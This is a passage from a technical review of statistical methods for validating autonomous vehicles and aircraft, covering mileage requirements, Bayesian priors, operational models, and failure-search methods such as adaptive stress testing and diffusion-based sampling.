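| The vehicle's own rate to within 20%, if it equals the human rate | 8.8 billion (400 years) | 125 million (5.7 years) | 51 million (2.3 years) |
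| A rate below the human one, if the vehicle is really 20% better | 11 billion (500 years) | 161 million (7.3 years) | 65 million (3 years) |

The 275 million miles again come from the rule of three, since 3 divided by 1.09 × 10⁻⁸ is 275 million. The 8.8 billion miles come from the Monte Carlo formula. A 95 per cent confidence interval of plus or minus 20 per cent corresponds to a standard error of about 10 per cent, so the test has to run until roughly 100 people have died. Kalra and Paddock's exact figure is 96 deaths.

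The 11 billion miles also reflect a requirement that a vehicle which really is 20 per cent better have an 80 per cent chance of passing. Without that requirement, the distance falls to 5 billion miles, but the better vehicle would fail the test half the time. The distance grows quickly as the improvement shrinks, reaching 215 billion miles for a vehicle 5 per cent safer than human drivers.

Kalra and Paddock chose assumptions that kept the mileages low. They treated the human death rate as an exactly known constant, although it had fallen from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 and may keep falling. They used reported injuries and crashes, although drivers fail to report many of them. The calculations are also valid only if the vehicle and its surroundings do not change during the test, which is implausible for a 12-year programme and even more so for a 500-year one. The benchmark covers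 all vehicles on all roads, including motorcycles, so a robotaxi confined to city streets would need a different one.

The conclusion that developers cannot demonstrate safety through test driving before release holds firmly for deaths. It is weaker for injuries and crashes, because a large commercial fleet can drive the required distances, although its vehicles are already carrying passengers by then.

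### What earlier evidence can add

None of these calculations uses anything the developers knew before the test, such as how carefully they built the system. Bayesian statistics can include it. An assessor expresses this knowledge as a probability distribution over possible failure rates, called the prior, and updates it with the test results to obtain the posterior.

Littlewood and Strigini examined how much this helps in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, also published in 1993. Suppose an assessor starts with no opinion and treats all failure rates as equally plausible. After t hours without a failure, the probability of surviving another s hours is

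t/(t + s)

After 1,000 failure-free hours, the system has an even chance of surviving another 1,000, which is far below the reliability that aviation requires. To conclude that it has an even chance of surviving a million hours, the assessor needs a prior equivalent to the other 999,000 failure-free hours. Bayesian statistics justifies combining the prior with the test results, but for a very demanding target, almost all of the final confidence comes from the prior, which the assessor has to justify by some other means.

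Assessors often choose a standard mathematical curve as the prior because it is convenient, but when the data contain few or no failures, the shape of that curve can determine the result. Conservative Bayesian inference tries to avoid this by having assessors state only the beliefs that evidence can support. It then finds the prior that gives the least confidence in the system among all those consistent with these beliefs.

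Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, applied the method to the RAND problem. Let X be the unknown probability of a fatal event per mile. Their assessor states two beliefs:

- With probability θ, the vehicle meets its engineering goal, so that X is no greater than ε.
- X is certainly no smaller than some floor, such as 10⁻¹⁵, because a tyre or an engine can always fail.

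The assessor wants to claim that X is no greater than p, a looser limit than ε. If no fatal event occurs, the worst prior contains only two possible vehicles. One, with probability θ, has a rate of exactly ε and so only just meets the goal. The other, with probability 1 − θ, has a rate just above p. It violates the claim by the smallest possible margin, which makes it the hardest unsafe vehicle to expose by driving. After n miles without a fatality, the assessor's confidence in the claim is at least

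θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

Setting this equal to the required confidence c and solving for n gives, to a close approximation,

n = ln[c(1 − θ) / ((1 − c)θ)] / (p − ε)

Zhao and colleagues set p at the human rate of 1.09 × 10⁻⁸ and ε at one-hundredth of it. With θ at 90 per cent, the vehicle needs 69 million fatality-free miles for 95 per cent confidence, a quarter of the RAND figure. With θ at 10 per cent, it needs 476 million.

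| Prior confidence that the vehicle is 100 times safer than human drivers | Fatality-free miles needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 476 million |
| 50% | 273 million |
| 80% | 144 million |
| 90% | 69 million |
| 95% | 0 |

An assessor who gives the vehicle an even chance of meeting its goal needs almost exactly RAND's 275 million miles of testing. One who is already 95 per cent sure needs none, because the prior belief implies the claim. One who is 90 per cent sure needs 69 million miles, though few experts could defend the difference between 90 and 95 per cent.

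The engineering goal matters just as much. If θ stays at 90 per cent but the developers aimed only to be 10 per cent safer than human drivers, the distance rises to about 685 million miles. The two vehicles in the worst prior are then so alike that telling them apart takes a great deal of driving. No amount of driving can support a claim stricter than the goal, because the assessor has stated no belief about how the probability is spread below that goal.

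The figure of 69 million miles therefore depends on the assessor having a very strong opinion. Zhao and colleagues suggest that this opinion could come from a simple safety subsystem that brings the car to a stop and contains no machine learning, so that engineers can verify it by conventional methods. The assessor would ask what fraction of similar subsystems, verified in the same way, later proved free of dangerous faults. This is a reasonable question, but there is no long record of driverless cars from which to answer it. It also leaves out cases where stopping is dangerous or where the subsystem relies on the same faulty view of the road as the main driving system. The method makes the assessor's opinion explicit, so no one can add to it unnoticed, but it does not ensure that the opinion is correct.

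### When a failure occurs or the system changes

Suppose a vehicle has a fatal crash after driving its 69 million miles. If the company keeps the same prior beliefs and wants to make the same claim, the theorem in Zhao and colleagues' paper implies a total of about 1.6 billion miles, compared with 435 million under the classical method. The total is so high because the death changes which prior is the worst one consistent with those beliefs. Under the new one, a vehicle that meets its goal has a fatality rate at the floor of 10⁻¹⁵, so a death in 69 million miles is strong evidence that this vehicle does not meet the goal.

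The floor makes practically no difference when there have been no deaths. After a death, raising it from 10⁻¹⁵ to 10⁻¹² cuts the total required from 1.6 billion miles to about 0.9 billion, and an assessor would struggle to justify choosing one floor over the other.

Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, considered a monitor that checks a car's planned movements and either allows them or intervenes. The monitor can fail by intervening needlessly or by missing a real danger. Suppose the assessor states a floor only for the two kinds of failure combined, and the monitor then makes one needless intervention. They found that a finite number of further successes restores the assessor's confidence if the log records only "one failure". If the log also records which kind of failure it was, the guaranteed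 confidence drops to zero and no amount of successful operation restores it.

This happens because the stated beliefs leave room for a sceptic who thinks that a good monitor never intervenes needlessly and fails only by missing dangers. For this sceptic, one needless intervention proves that the monitor is not good. Few people would hold this view, so the zero reflects the stated beliefs more than the quality of the monitor. But the assessor with the vaguer log had little reason to be more confident, since the only difference was a missing detail. Salako and Muhammad show that a separate floor for each kind of failure makes the required number finite again. The assessor then needs evidence for two very small numbers instead of one.

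Changes to the vehicle or its surroundings raise a similar difficulty, because the earlier miles were driven by the old version or in the old city. Zhao and colleagues let the assessor state a probability φ that the new failure rate is no worse than the old one. A vehicle that has completed its 69 million miles in one city and is about to move to another needs no more miles if φ is 100 per cent. If φ is 99 per cent, it needs another 19 million miles without a fatality, and if φ is 80 per cent, about 170 million.

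That last figure is more than twice what the first city required, even though the assessor now has more evidence, because the 90 per cent belief in the engineering goal applied to the first city. For the second, the assessor has only the weaker belief that it is probably no more dangerous than the first. To justify a higher φ, the company would have to show how the two cities compare in weather, roads and traffic.

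## Modelling the operating environment when inputs have many dimensions

Dangerous situations can be more common in one season than in another, even within the same city. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) therefore describes a vehicle's operating conditions as a probability distribution rather than a list. In the paper's example, 14 per cent of a car's scenarios are adverse in winter, compared with 9 per cent in summer. If the car failed only in adverse scenarios, and an adverse scenario was equally likely to cause a failure in either season, its failure probability would be about a third lower in summer. Even if an assessor is 90 per cent sure that summer is no more dangerous, 1,000 winter scenarios without a failure replace only about 120 summer ones under the paper's assumptions.

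This distribution is the operational model, p(x). More simulation runs cannot correct a mistake in it, because they only bring the estimate closer to the failure probability in the wrong environment.

### How one input can change the result tenfold

Suppose an automatic landing system hits the ground short of the runway whenever its height sensor reads more than 9.5 metres too high. Engineers model the sensor's error as a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of σ. The failure probability per landing is then

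P(fail) = 1 − Φ(9.5/σ)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a normally distributed quantity is less than z standard deviations above its mean.

| Standard deviation of the error, σ | 9.5 metres as a multiple of σ | Failure probability per landing |
|---|---|---|
| 2.00 metres | 4.75 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 2.23 metres | 4.26 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ |

The landing system is identical in both rows, but an extra 23 centimetres of spread makes it fail ten times as often. The effect is this large because failures occur far out in the tail of the distribution, where the normal curve falls steeply. Rarer failures are more sensitive to the spread. If the system fails once in 1,000 landings, the spread must widen by 33 per cent to make failures ten times as frequent, but if it fails once in a billion, 7 per cent is enough.

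Engineers would struggle to distinguish the two sensors using a short record, because an estimate of σ from 50 landings has a standard error of about 10 per cent, roughly the difference between the two rows.

### From two parameters to millions of pixels

The simplest inputs stay fixed throughout a scenario. Moss and colleagues varied two such inputs for their runway detector, the glide slope angle and the distance to the runway. With 500 values for each, a grid of all combinations has 250,000 cells. Five inputs with 500 values each would give about 3 × 10¹³ cells, and evaluating them all would take about a year even at a microsecond per cell.

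Other inputs change during the scenario, such as gusts of wind or errors in a sensor's successive readings. Two noise values at each of 100 time steps make a 200-dimensional input. Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer (2024), in *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals*, build the model for such a sequence one step at a time. If the disturbances are the only source of randomness after the start, the probability density of a whole scenario is

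p(s₁) × d(x₁ | s₁) × d(x₂ | s₂) × … × d(x_T | s_T)

Here s₁ is the starting state, such as the positions and speeds of all the vehicles, and d(x_t | s_t) describes how likely each disturbance is in the state at step t. Engineers only have to specify d, which can, for example, make a camera's errors larger at long range. But successive disturbances are related only through the state. If a sensor has a calibration error that lasts for the whole landing, the state must include that error, or the model will draw each reading's error independently.

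Raw sensor data has by far the most dimensions. A colour image of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels contains three million numbers, and almost every combination of values looks like static. Nobody can directly specify which combinations a camera will record on approach to a runway.

The table compares some of these inputs. The driving, lunar lander and F-16 examples come from *Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (Delecki, Schlichting and colleagues, 2024).

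| Input | Dimensions |
|---|---|
| Glide slope angle and distance to the runway | 2 |
| Errors in another car's observed position and velocity, 4 values × 24 steps | 96 |
| Errors in a lunar lander's observed position and orientation, 2 values × 200 steps | 400 |
| Errors in an F-16's observed orientation and rotation, 6 values × 200 steps | 1,200 |
| One colour image of 1,000 × 1,000 pixels | 3,000,000 |

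The number of runs that random sampling needs does not depend on the number of inputs, but engineers still have to specify how the inputs vary together. With 200 inputs, 19,900 pairs might be correlated. Methods that need fewer runs than random sampling also tend to become less reliable as inputs are added. Both problems are reasons to describe the environment with fewer variables.

### Ways to reduce the number of inputs

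One way to model image inputs is to describe each scene by a few physical parameters and render the image from them. The estimated failure probability then covers only the scenes that the parameters and the renderer can produce. If every simulated runway is dry, the estimate excludes failures on snowy runways, however common snow is in service. Leaving a condition out of the parameters does less harm if the simulator still varies it at random, because its effect is then averaged into the failure rate.

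Guidance on aviation software that contains machine learning is meant to prevent such gaps. *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (2025) proposes a way to meet EASA's objectives that requires developers to state both the range and the distribution of each operating parameter. Under this framework, a description of the domain is complete only if it includes every safety-relevant attribute, but developers may overlook one, as in the leap-day example.

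Engineers can also split a scenario into parts. In a method that Corso and colleagues describe, testers simulate a car with each of the other road users separately, estimate how likely each one is to cause a failure, and combine the estimates with a simple rule, such as taking the highest. If four road users have five inputs each, with ten possible values per input, this replaces 10²⁰ combinations with 4 × 10⁵.

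Splitting the scenario can hide failures that involve several road users at once. A car may brake safely for a pedestrian and drive safely in front of a lorry, but be hit by the lorry when the car brakes for the pedestrian. Testers can add a correction learned from simulations of the complete scene. This increased the number of failures found in a complex driving environment. *Algorithms for black-box safety validation* (Corso, 2021) also reports that combining the separate solutions worked better than learning from scratch. These results support using the method to find failures, but they are weaker evidence that it estimates the probability of failure correctly.

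Another approach analyses the camera system separately from the rest of the vehicle. Corso and colleagues describe how Dreossi and colleagues replaced the network that interprets images with two simple stand-ins, one that was always right and one that performed as badly as possible. Testers then need to search for dangerous images only in situations where the vehicle is safe with the perfect stand-in but fails with the bad one. In other situations, either the vehicle is safe however badly the network interprets the images, or the fault lies elsewhere. The method assumes that the bad stand-in is the worst case, which is not obvious. A detector that loses and regains a pedestrian several times might make the braking software perform worse than one that never sees the pedestrian.

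Many studies simplify the problem by considering a single kind of scenario. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (2025) notes that such work typically leaves out a distribution over the whole operational design domain. Converting a failure probability of one in 10,000 each time another car cuts in to a rate per mile requires knowing how often cars cut in. Adding up the rates for a list of scenario types also treats any type missing from the list as perfectly safe.

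Engineers can also learn a compact representation by training a neural network to compress recorded images or trajectories into a few dozen numbers and reconstruct the originals from them. They then vary those numbers instead of the raw data. The network learns most from common cases, so it may reconstruct a rare object badly or leave it out. Learned models of failures have a similar problem. *Robust Planning for Autonomous Vehicles with Diffusion-Based Failure Samplers* (2025) first trained one model to generate collisions at an intersection. Collisions with cars from the north were much more frequent and soon dominated the training data, and the model missed collisions with cars from other directions. The paper therefore trained a separate model for each direction.

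### Which inputs matter for rare failures

The remaining option is to drop inputs that barely affect failure, which requires measuring each input's effect. Testing inputs individually can be misleading. Suppose a landing system fails whenever fog and a strong crosswind coincide, and only then. Each occurs independently in 10 per cent of landings, so the failure probability is 1 per cent. In fog, 90 per cent of landings still succeed, and the same is true in a strong crosswind, so neither input alone predicts failure well. An engineer who dropped both for that reason would remove the cause of every failure from the model.

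Shapley effects address this problem by borrowing a method from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its players. The players here are the inputs. The value of a group of inputs u is the share of the variation in failure that they explain:

v(u) = Var[P(fail | u)] / [P(1 − P)]

P is the overall failure probability, and P(fail | u) is the failure probability when the values of the inputs in u are known. If the inputs completely determine whether the system fails, v is 0 when u contains no inputs and 1 when it contains all of them. To find an input's Shapley effect, engineers add the inputs to u one by one, record how much v rises when they add that input, and average the rise over every possible order. Shapley effects are never negative and sum to 1.

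In the example, fog alone explains about 9 per cent of the variation, which is what it adds if it joins first. If it joins after wind, it adds the remaining 91 per cent. The average is 50 per cent, so fog and wind each receive half the credit.

Calculating v directly takes far too many runs when failures are rare. Monteiro, Morio and colleagues (2026), in *High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation*, rewrite it so that it needs only a sample of failures, an estimate of P and the operational model:

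v(u) = [P/(1 − P)] × (R(u) − 1)

For each failure, engineers take the values of u and divide their probability density among failures by their density in service. R(u) is the average of this ratio over all failures. In the example, fog is present in every failure but in only a tenth of landings, so R is 10 and v is (0.01/0.99) × 9, or 0.09 as before.

Thirty inputs can form over a billion groups, so Monteiro and colleagues average over randomly chosen orders of the inputs. They tested the method on a simple function with 30 correlated inputs and a failure probability of about one in 1,000. The calculation used 5,000 failures and 100 random orders, and took under an hour and a half on a desktop computer. Its estimates were often close to the reference values, though somewhat offset. It needed no new simulations, but collecting 5,000 failures by random sampling would take about five million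 runs. The method therefore does little to reduce the computation needed for a first estimate, and is more useful for deciding which inputs to study in the next version of the system.

A second test used a model of how fast forest fires spread, with ten inputs, two of them strongly correlated. Monteiro and colleagues estimated the densities in three ways. The three results agreed with one another but missed the reference values, possibly because they shared an error. The method's error bounds would not account for such an error, because they measure how much the estimate varies around its own average, which may itself be wrong.

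Shapley effects can also be positive for an input that has no influence on the outcome. Suppose the fog example includes a humidity reading that the landing system never uses but that is high exactly when there is fog. Fog's share falls from 50 per cent to 18, humidity also receives 18, and wind's rises to 64. A large Shapley effect therefore does not prove that an input causes failures.

A small effect is not always a good reason to drop an input, because the size of the effect depends on the operational model. Ice will have almost no effect in a model of a warm city, but it may matter a great deal when the vehicle moves to a colder one. Even in the same city, an input responsible for 1 per cent of failures will account for all the remaining failures once engineers have fixed the causes of the other 99 per cent.

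### Where the probabilities come from

Once engineers have chosen the inputs, they need a probability distribution for them. If they fit it to recorded operations, they can estimate how often the system would fail if future operations resembled the recorded ones. Moss and colleagues recommend learning the model from flight data for this reason. But Salako and Muhammad warn that operational data can cluster by route and weather and can drift as conditions change. A thousand landings in one calm week at one airport provide much less information than a thousand spread over a year. Records of human-piloted flights also reflect the pilots' choices, such as diverting to another airport in a storm, which an autonomous system may not make.

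Expert judgement can cover conditions that nobody has recorded, but the resulting failure probability then depends on the experts' beliefs, and a single figure does not show how uncertain those beliefs are. For example, if an expert gives a fairly narrow range of 1.8 to 2.3 metres for the standard deviation of the height sensor's error, the failure probability could still be anywhere from 6.5 × 10⁻⁸ to 1.8 × 10⁻⁵ per landing, a nearly 300-fold range.

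Engineers can instead start from a requirement that limits the sensor's error. If the sensor meets the requirement, the system fails no more often than the stated rate. This lets engineers assess the landing system before choosing a sensor, but someone must later show that the actual sensor complies.

The requirement must also limit how often errors large enough to cause a failure occur. Suppose it states that the height error must be within 4 metres on 95 per cent of landings. A sensor with normally distributed errors that just meets this requirement gives a failure probability of about 1.6 × 10⁻⁶. A sensor that is nearly perfect on 95 per cent of landings and reads 10 metres too high on the rest also complies, but it causes a failure on one landing in 20. Engineers who assume a normal distribution are adding a condition that the requirement does not contain. Limiting errors above 9.5 metres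 to one landing in ten million would bound the failure probability without any assumption about the shape of the distribution.

### Tails and correlations

Records contain plenty of information about ordinary errors, but failures usually depend on extreme ones. In *Model Validation and Uncertainty Quantification, Volume 3*, Ben-Haim and Cogan analyse a system that fails only when a random property exceeds a threshold outside the range in which its distribution is known. The estimated failure probability then depends on the curve engineers use to extend the distribution beyond their data.

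The choice of curve can matter more than its spread. Suppose the height sensor's errors have a standard deviation of 2.00 metres but follow a logistic distribution, another bell-shaped curve with slightly heavier tails. In 1,000 landings, the normal curve predicts about 46 errors larger than 4 metres in either direction, and the logistic curve about 52. Chance could easily produce that difference. However, the probability of a failure, meaning an error beyond 9.5 metres, is 1.8 × 10⁻⁴ under the logistic curve, about 180 times higher than under the normal curve. Counting such errors directly could take millions of landings, which simulation was meant to make unnecessary.

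Correlations are hard to learn because even very weak ones can add up. Suppose a different system averages 100 height readings and fails if the average error exceeds some limit. If the errors are independent, they mostly cancel out, and the system fails once in a million landings. Now add a calibration error that stays constant during each landing but varies between landings, with a standard deviation one-tenth that of the noise in a single reading. The correlation between any two readings is only about 0.01, but because the calibration error does not cancel out, it doubles the variance of the average. The failure probability rises to about four in 10,000, nearly 400 times higher.

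An engineer who examined one pair of readings would need about 10,000 landings before the standard error was as small as this correlation. The engineer would find the problem after about 50 landings by comparing the averages of whole landings, but would have to think of making that comparison.

A graph in which each variable depends directly on only a few others can model many correlations at once. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) uses such a graph for variables that affect a vehicle's safety. For instance, rain makes the road wet, and a wet road lengthens the braking distance. Modelling twenty yes-or-no variables takes over a million probabilities if every combination needs its own, but at most 80 if each variable depends directly on no more than two others. Leaving out a link assumes that one variable does not directly affect another. If rain also blinds the camera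 and the graph omits this, the simulator will produce too few cases in which poor visibility and a long braking distance occur together. The paper also calls for engineers to quantify the uncertainty that remains when data are scarce.

According to *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025), it is still an open question how to estimate all these quantities reliably. The paper predicts that data from carmakers' fleets will supply some of them, but that others may remain impossible to estimate because they concern very rare events. It suggests varying the model's parameters to see which ones change the accident rate most, then collecting data on those. For the height sensor, this would mean investigating what could cause an error of 9 or 10 metres, since another thousand ordinary landings would probably not include one.

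## Searching for likely failures

The landing system with the faulty height sensor fails when a single variable, the sensor's error, exceeds 9.5 metres. But when a scenario contains hundreds of disturbances, nobody knows in advance which combinations are dangerous, and random sampling may need millions of runs to find one. A search algorithm can find one in fewer runs because it uses the results of earlier runs to choose the next.

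To guide the search, the simulator has to measure how close each run came to failing. Engineers call this margin the run's robustness. It is positive if the system met the requirement and negative if the system violated it. *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak, 2026) gives the example of a simulated car that must not exceed 120 mph in its first 20 seconds. The robustness is 120 minus the car's top speed in that time. If the driver eases off the throttle just before the 20 seconds are up, the car reaches 119.6 mph and the robustness is 0.4. Keeping the throttle fully open takes the car to 120.2 mph, a failure with a robustness of −0.2.

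Ten random searches of up to 1,500 runs each all missed this failure, probably because random throttle settings are rarely close to the maximum several times in a row. A pass-or-fail test would also treat the run at 119.6 mph the same as one at 30 mph. With robustness, an algorithm can start from the faster run and adjust it.

A search that adjusts the best run so far can get stuck when every small change makes that run safer, even though a failure exists elsewhere. Corso and colleagues describe several ways to avoid this, including simulated annealing, which sometimes accepts a safer run, with a probability that shrinks the more safety increases. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues instead gave a language model the requirement, the names of the inputs and the results of recent runs, and had it choose each input. For six of 21 requirements, it found a failure on its first run in every trial. It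 could do this because names such as "throttle" and "speed" suggest what to try, whereas a purely numerical method has no information to guide its first choice.

### Adaptive stress testing

A search for any failure may return one that hardly matters. For example, an oncoming car can always swerve into the lane at the last moment, and no driving system could avoid the crash. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, therefore look for the most likely failure. Their method treats the simulation as a sequential decision problem. At each time step, an adversary observes the state of the simulation and picks a disturbance, such as a gust of wind or a sensor error. The system under test then responds as it would in service.

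The adversary is a reinforcement learning algorithm, which learns from repeated runs to choose whatever earns the most reward. The reward has three parts:

- At every step, the adversary receives log p(x_t | s_t), the logarithm of the disturbance's probability density in the current state.
- If the run ends in a failure, it receives a fixed bonus.
- If the run ends safely, it pays a penalty equal to the miss distance, such as the smallest gap between two aircraft.

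Adding the logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the densities, so among runs that end in failure, the one with the highest total reward is also the most likely. Suppose the disturbances are independent and normally distributed, and the aircraft crashes if gusts push it by a total of four standard deviations. A gust of z standard deviations reduces the total reward by z²/2 compared with still air. One gust of four standard deviations reduces it by 8, while four gusts of one standard deviation reduce it by only 2. The second sequence is e⁶, or about 400, times as likely, so the adversary learns to produce it.

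The gap between the bonus and the penalty has to be large enough that an unlikely collision scores higher than a likely near miss. The miss distance also matters early on, before the adversary has caused any failures, because it shows which runs came closest.

Some simulators do not reveal their state. In that case the adversary chooses the seed of the random number generator at each step, and can return to an earlier situation by replaying the same seeds from the start. Lee and colleagues searched these sequences with Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree whose branches are seeds. At each fork, the algorithm follows the seed with the highest value of

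Q + c √(ln N / n)

Here Q is the average reward that followed this seed, N is the number of visits to the fork, n is the number of times the algorithm has tried the seed, and c is a constant. The second term is largest for seeds the algorithm has rarely tried, which keeps the search from settling too early on one kind of failure. The algorithm occasionally adds a new seed, and it uses random seeds to complete the run beyond the edge of the tree.

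### The tests on aircraft collision avoidance

Lee and colleagues applied the method to prototypes of ACAS X, which warns pilots of a possible collision and tells them to climb or descend. They had only the compiled software. The simulated pilots obeyed a first instruction after five seconds and later ones after three, and the adversary otherwise controlled how they flew. A failure was a near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

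Researchers searched for near collisions in 100 two-aircraft encounters, using 2,000 iterations for each, and found them in 18 encounters. The aircraft's starting positions came from a statistical model of US radar data. In a separate comparison on 100 such encounters, random sampling found no near collisions in the same computing time as the search. With three aircraft, the search found near collisions in 25 of 100 encounters.

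Some three-aircraft failures exposed a design problem. The aircraft coordinated in pairs, and occasionally all three received conflicting messages. The system then told them all to hold the same climb rate, so they closed in on one another without gaining vertical separation. The developers already knew about this and were working on it. Other failures happened only when pilots manoeuvred sharply against an instruction before obeying it, or turned suddenly towards another aircraft's altitude. Lee and colleagues thought the sudden manoeuvres were even rarer than their model implied, because the simulation left out the early traffic alerts that pilots receive.

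The same method can compare two systems by running them side by side and rewarding failures that occur in only one. In 2,700 encounters, with ten paths kept from each, the researchers found 28 paths on which only ACAS X failed. The reverse comparison found 39 on which only its predecessor, TCAS, failed. Adaptive stress testing has since spread to other fields; *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026), for example, covers its use on ships.

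### Generating many different failures

An adversary that has found one high-reward way to cause a crash tends to repeat it rather than search for others. Engineers call this mode collapse, and it is a serious drawback if they want to fix every cause of failure.

Delecki and colleagues address it with diffusion-based failure sampling. A diffusion model is a neural network that learns to turn random noise into new examples resembling its training data, and is best known for generating images. Here it generates disturbance sequences:

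1. Draw sequences from the operational model, simulate them, and train the generator on the sequences and their robustness.
2. Ask the generator for new sequences that are closer to failure, and simulate those.
3. Set a cut-off so that the most dangerous 30 to 50 per cent of the new sequences fall below it.
4. Retrain the generator on the sequences below the cut-off and return to step 2, until the cut-off reaches failure.

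The first round does not have to produce any failures, because the generator can learn from the runs that came closest to failing. Delecki and colleagues tested the method on their 400-input lunar lander simulation. They first estimated the failure probability at 5.6 × 10⁻⁷ from two billion random landings, which would take 520 days on one processor core. The search was limited to 100,000 landings. That many random landings would have had about a one in 18 chance of including a failure, but after training, 67 per cent of the generator's sequences caused one.

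Adaptive stress testing did better on this measure, at 91 per cent, but its failures were much less varied. The diffusion model's failures included a similar one for 88 per cent of those from random sampling, compared with 3 per cent for adaptive stress testing.

Khandait, Biswas and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion-Guided Search via Exponential Tilting (DIFFTILT)*, separate the generator from the search. They train a diffusion model once, on inputs and the system behaviour that followed, and reuse it for every requirement. A second network learns a score S, which should be higher for runs closer to failure. DiffTilt then multiplies the generator's probability for each run by e^(βS), where a larger β favours high-scoring runs more strongly, and rescales the results so that they sum to 1. The real simulator runs only the candidate selected from those the model generates, and the result is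 used to improve the score.

If P is the generator's original failure rate, the new rate is

PA / [PA + (1 − P)B]

where A is the average of e^(βS) over failures and B is the average over safe runs. Suppose P is one in a million and every failure scores exactly 1 higher than every safe run. With β at 10, the failure rate rises to about 2 per cent, and with β at 20, it rises to 99.8 per cent. If the score is wrong and failures score 1 lower, β at 10 reduces the rate to one in 22 billion.

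Khandait and colleagues prove that the push never lowers the failure rate if, for any given score, a failure is at least as likely as a safe run to exceed it. This condition is reasonable, but it assumes that much of the hard part of the search is already done, because engineers have to learn the score before they have seen any failures. The proof also applies to failures under the learned generator, which may differ from the operational model, and the researchers warn that a larger β can magnify the difference.

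In the benchmarks, the success of the search depended heavily on the score. On a requirement about the spacing of five cars, a DiffTilt generator trained on 4,000 runs found a failure in every trial, after 10 to 18 simulations on average. FReaK, a leading method that fits a simplified model of the system, needed 110. But DiffTilt never found the full-throttle failure, which FReaK found after about five simulations. DiffTilt also failed on two requirements about gear changes. A gear is either engaged or not, so many different inputs have the same robustness and the score can't guide the search.

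### A test on commercial trucking software

Until recently, researchers had demonstrated these methods mostly on simple driving programs. *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (Warner, Eddy and colleagues, 2026) applies two of them to the driving software of Torc Robotics, an autonomous truck developer that supported the study. In the simulated scenario, another vehicle cuts into the truck's lane on a highway while noise distorts the truck's estimate of that vehicle's position.

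The noise follows a normal distribution with a mean of zero. Along the road, its standard deviation is 1 metre plus 2 per cent of the distance to the other vehicle, so it is 2 metres at a distance of 50 metres. Across the road, it is 0.2 metres plus about 0.6 per cent of the sideways distance. These figures are requirements for a sensor, not a description of Torc's sensors.

A simple textbook driving model crashed in 40.1 per cent of random runs. Torc's software did not crash in any.

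| | Random sampling | Adaptive stress testing | Diffusion-based sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training runs | None | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Collisions in training | | 87.7% | 2.4% |
| Evaluation runs | 2,000 | 300 | 300 |
| Collisions in evaluation | 0 | 94.6% | 9 runs (3%) |
| Evaluation time | 26.2 hours | 5.5 hours | 3.9 hours |
| Average log-probability of the noise | | −2,870 | −1,491 |
| Computing cost per collision | | $0.023 | $0.518 |

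The costs per collision include only the evaluation runs. They exclude the training both methods needed and the search for good adaptive stress testing settings, in which the researchers tried 15 combinations with 300 runs each. The expense was still small. At the same hourly price, the random runs cost about $31 and produced no collisions.

Adaptive stress testing produced collisions with far less computation, but these collisions were far less likely than the diffusion model's. The average log-probabilities differed by about 1,380, which corresponds to a factor of roughly 10⁶⁰⁰. That figure is crude because the totals depend on how long each run lasted before the collision, but it suggests that adaptive stress testing did not come close to finding the most likely failure, which was its goal. Its collisions were also more alike. The researchers grouped 300 of them into three patterns, and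 noise built from these patterns caused collisions in every scenario they tried. They describe the diffusion model's failures as more diverse, which fits the lunar lander results, but nine collisions are too few to show this convincingly.

Four of the nine collisions revealed no fault in the software, because avoiding them would have required braking harder than the truck could. Warner and colleagues attribute the other five to the planner, the part of the software that chooses the truck's path and speed. Another ten runs came within 1.5 seconds of a collision.

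The very low probabilities also depend on the noise model, which draws the error at each step independently. The researchers found that the position errors had to be biased to the left to cause a collision. A badly calibrated sensor could have that bias on every trip, so an engineer who dismissed these collisions because of their low log-probabilities might overlook a realistic fault.

### Why the search's failure rate is not the truck's

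After 1,000 practice runs, the adversary made Torc's trucks crash in 94.6 per cent of cut-ins. This figure measures the adversary's success at causing crashes, not how often the trucks crash in cut-ins generally. It also depends on the adversary's settings. When Warner and colleagues changed only its learning rate, from 0.0003 to 0.001, the share of runs that ended in a collision dropped from 96 to 3 per cent.

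A higher rate does not mean a more dangerous situation. In *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems*, Wang, Schlichting and colleagues (2025) simulated a car at a crossroads with a second car arriving from one of four directions. They estimated the true collision probabilities from up to 707 million random runs, then trained a diffusion model for each direction.

| Second car arrives from | Collisions in random runs | Collisions in the diffusion model's runs |
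|---|---|---|
| South | 0.000145% | 21.3% |
| West | 0.0022% | 0.9% |
| East | 0.0092% | 1.6% |
| North | 0.076% | 0.5% |

Collisions with cars from the north were about 520 times as likely as collisions with cars from the south, but the search produced them less than a fortieth as often. Engineers who used the search results to decide which direction to fix first would have started with the safest one. To estimate a probability from these results, they have to weight each run by its probability under the operational model divided by its probability under the search. This gives less weight to runs that the search favours, but it requires knowing both distributions.

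By the rule of three, the 2,000 random runs of Torc's software give an upper bound on the probability of a collision of 3/2,000, or 0.15 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence. The bound applies only to this cut-in manoeuvre under this noise model. It is also weak, since a truck that met two such cut-ins a day and crashed at that rate would have a collision about once a year. The true probability could be just below the bound or a billion times lower. The searches do not help to determine which, because they show only that collisions are possible under the noise model.

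### When a search finds nothing

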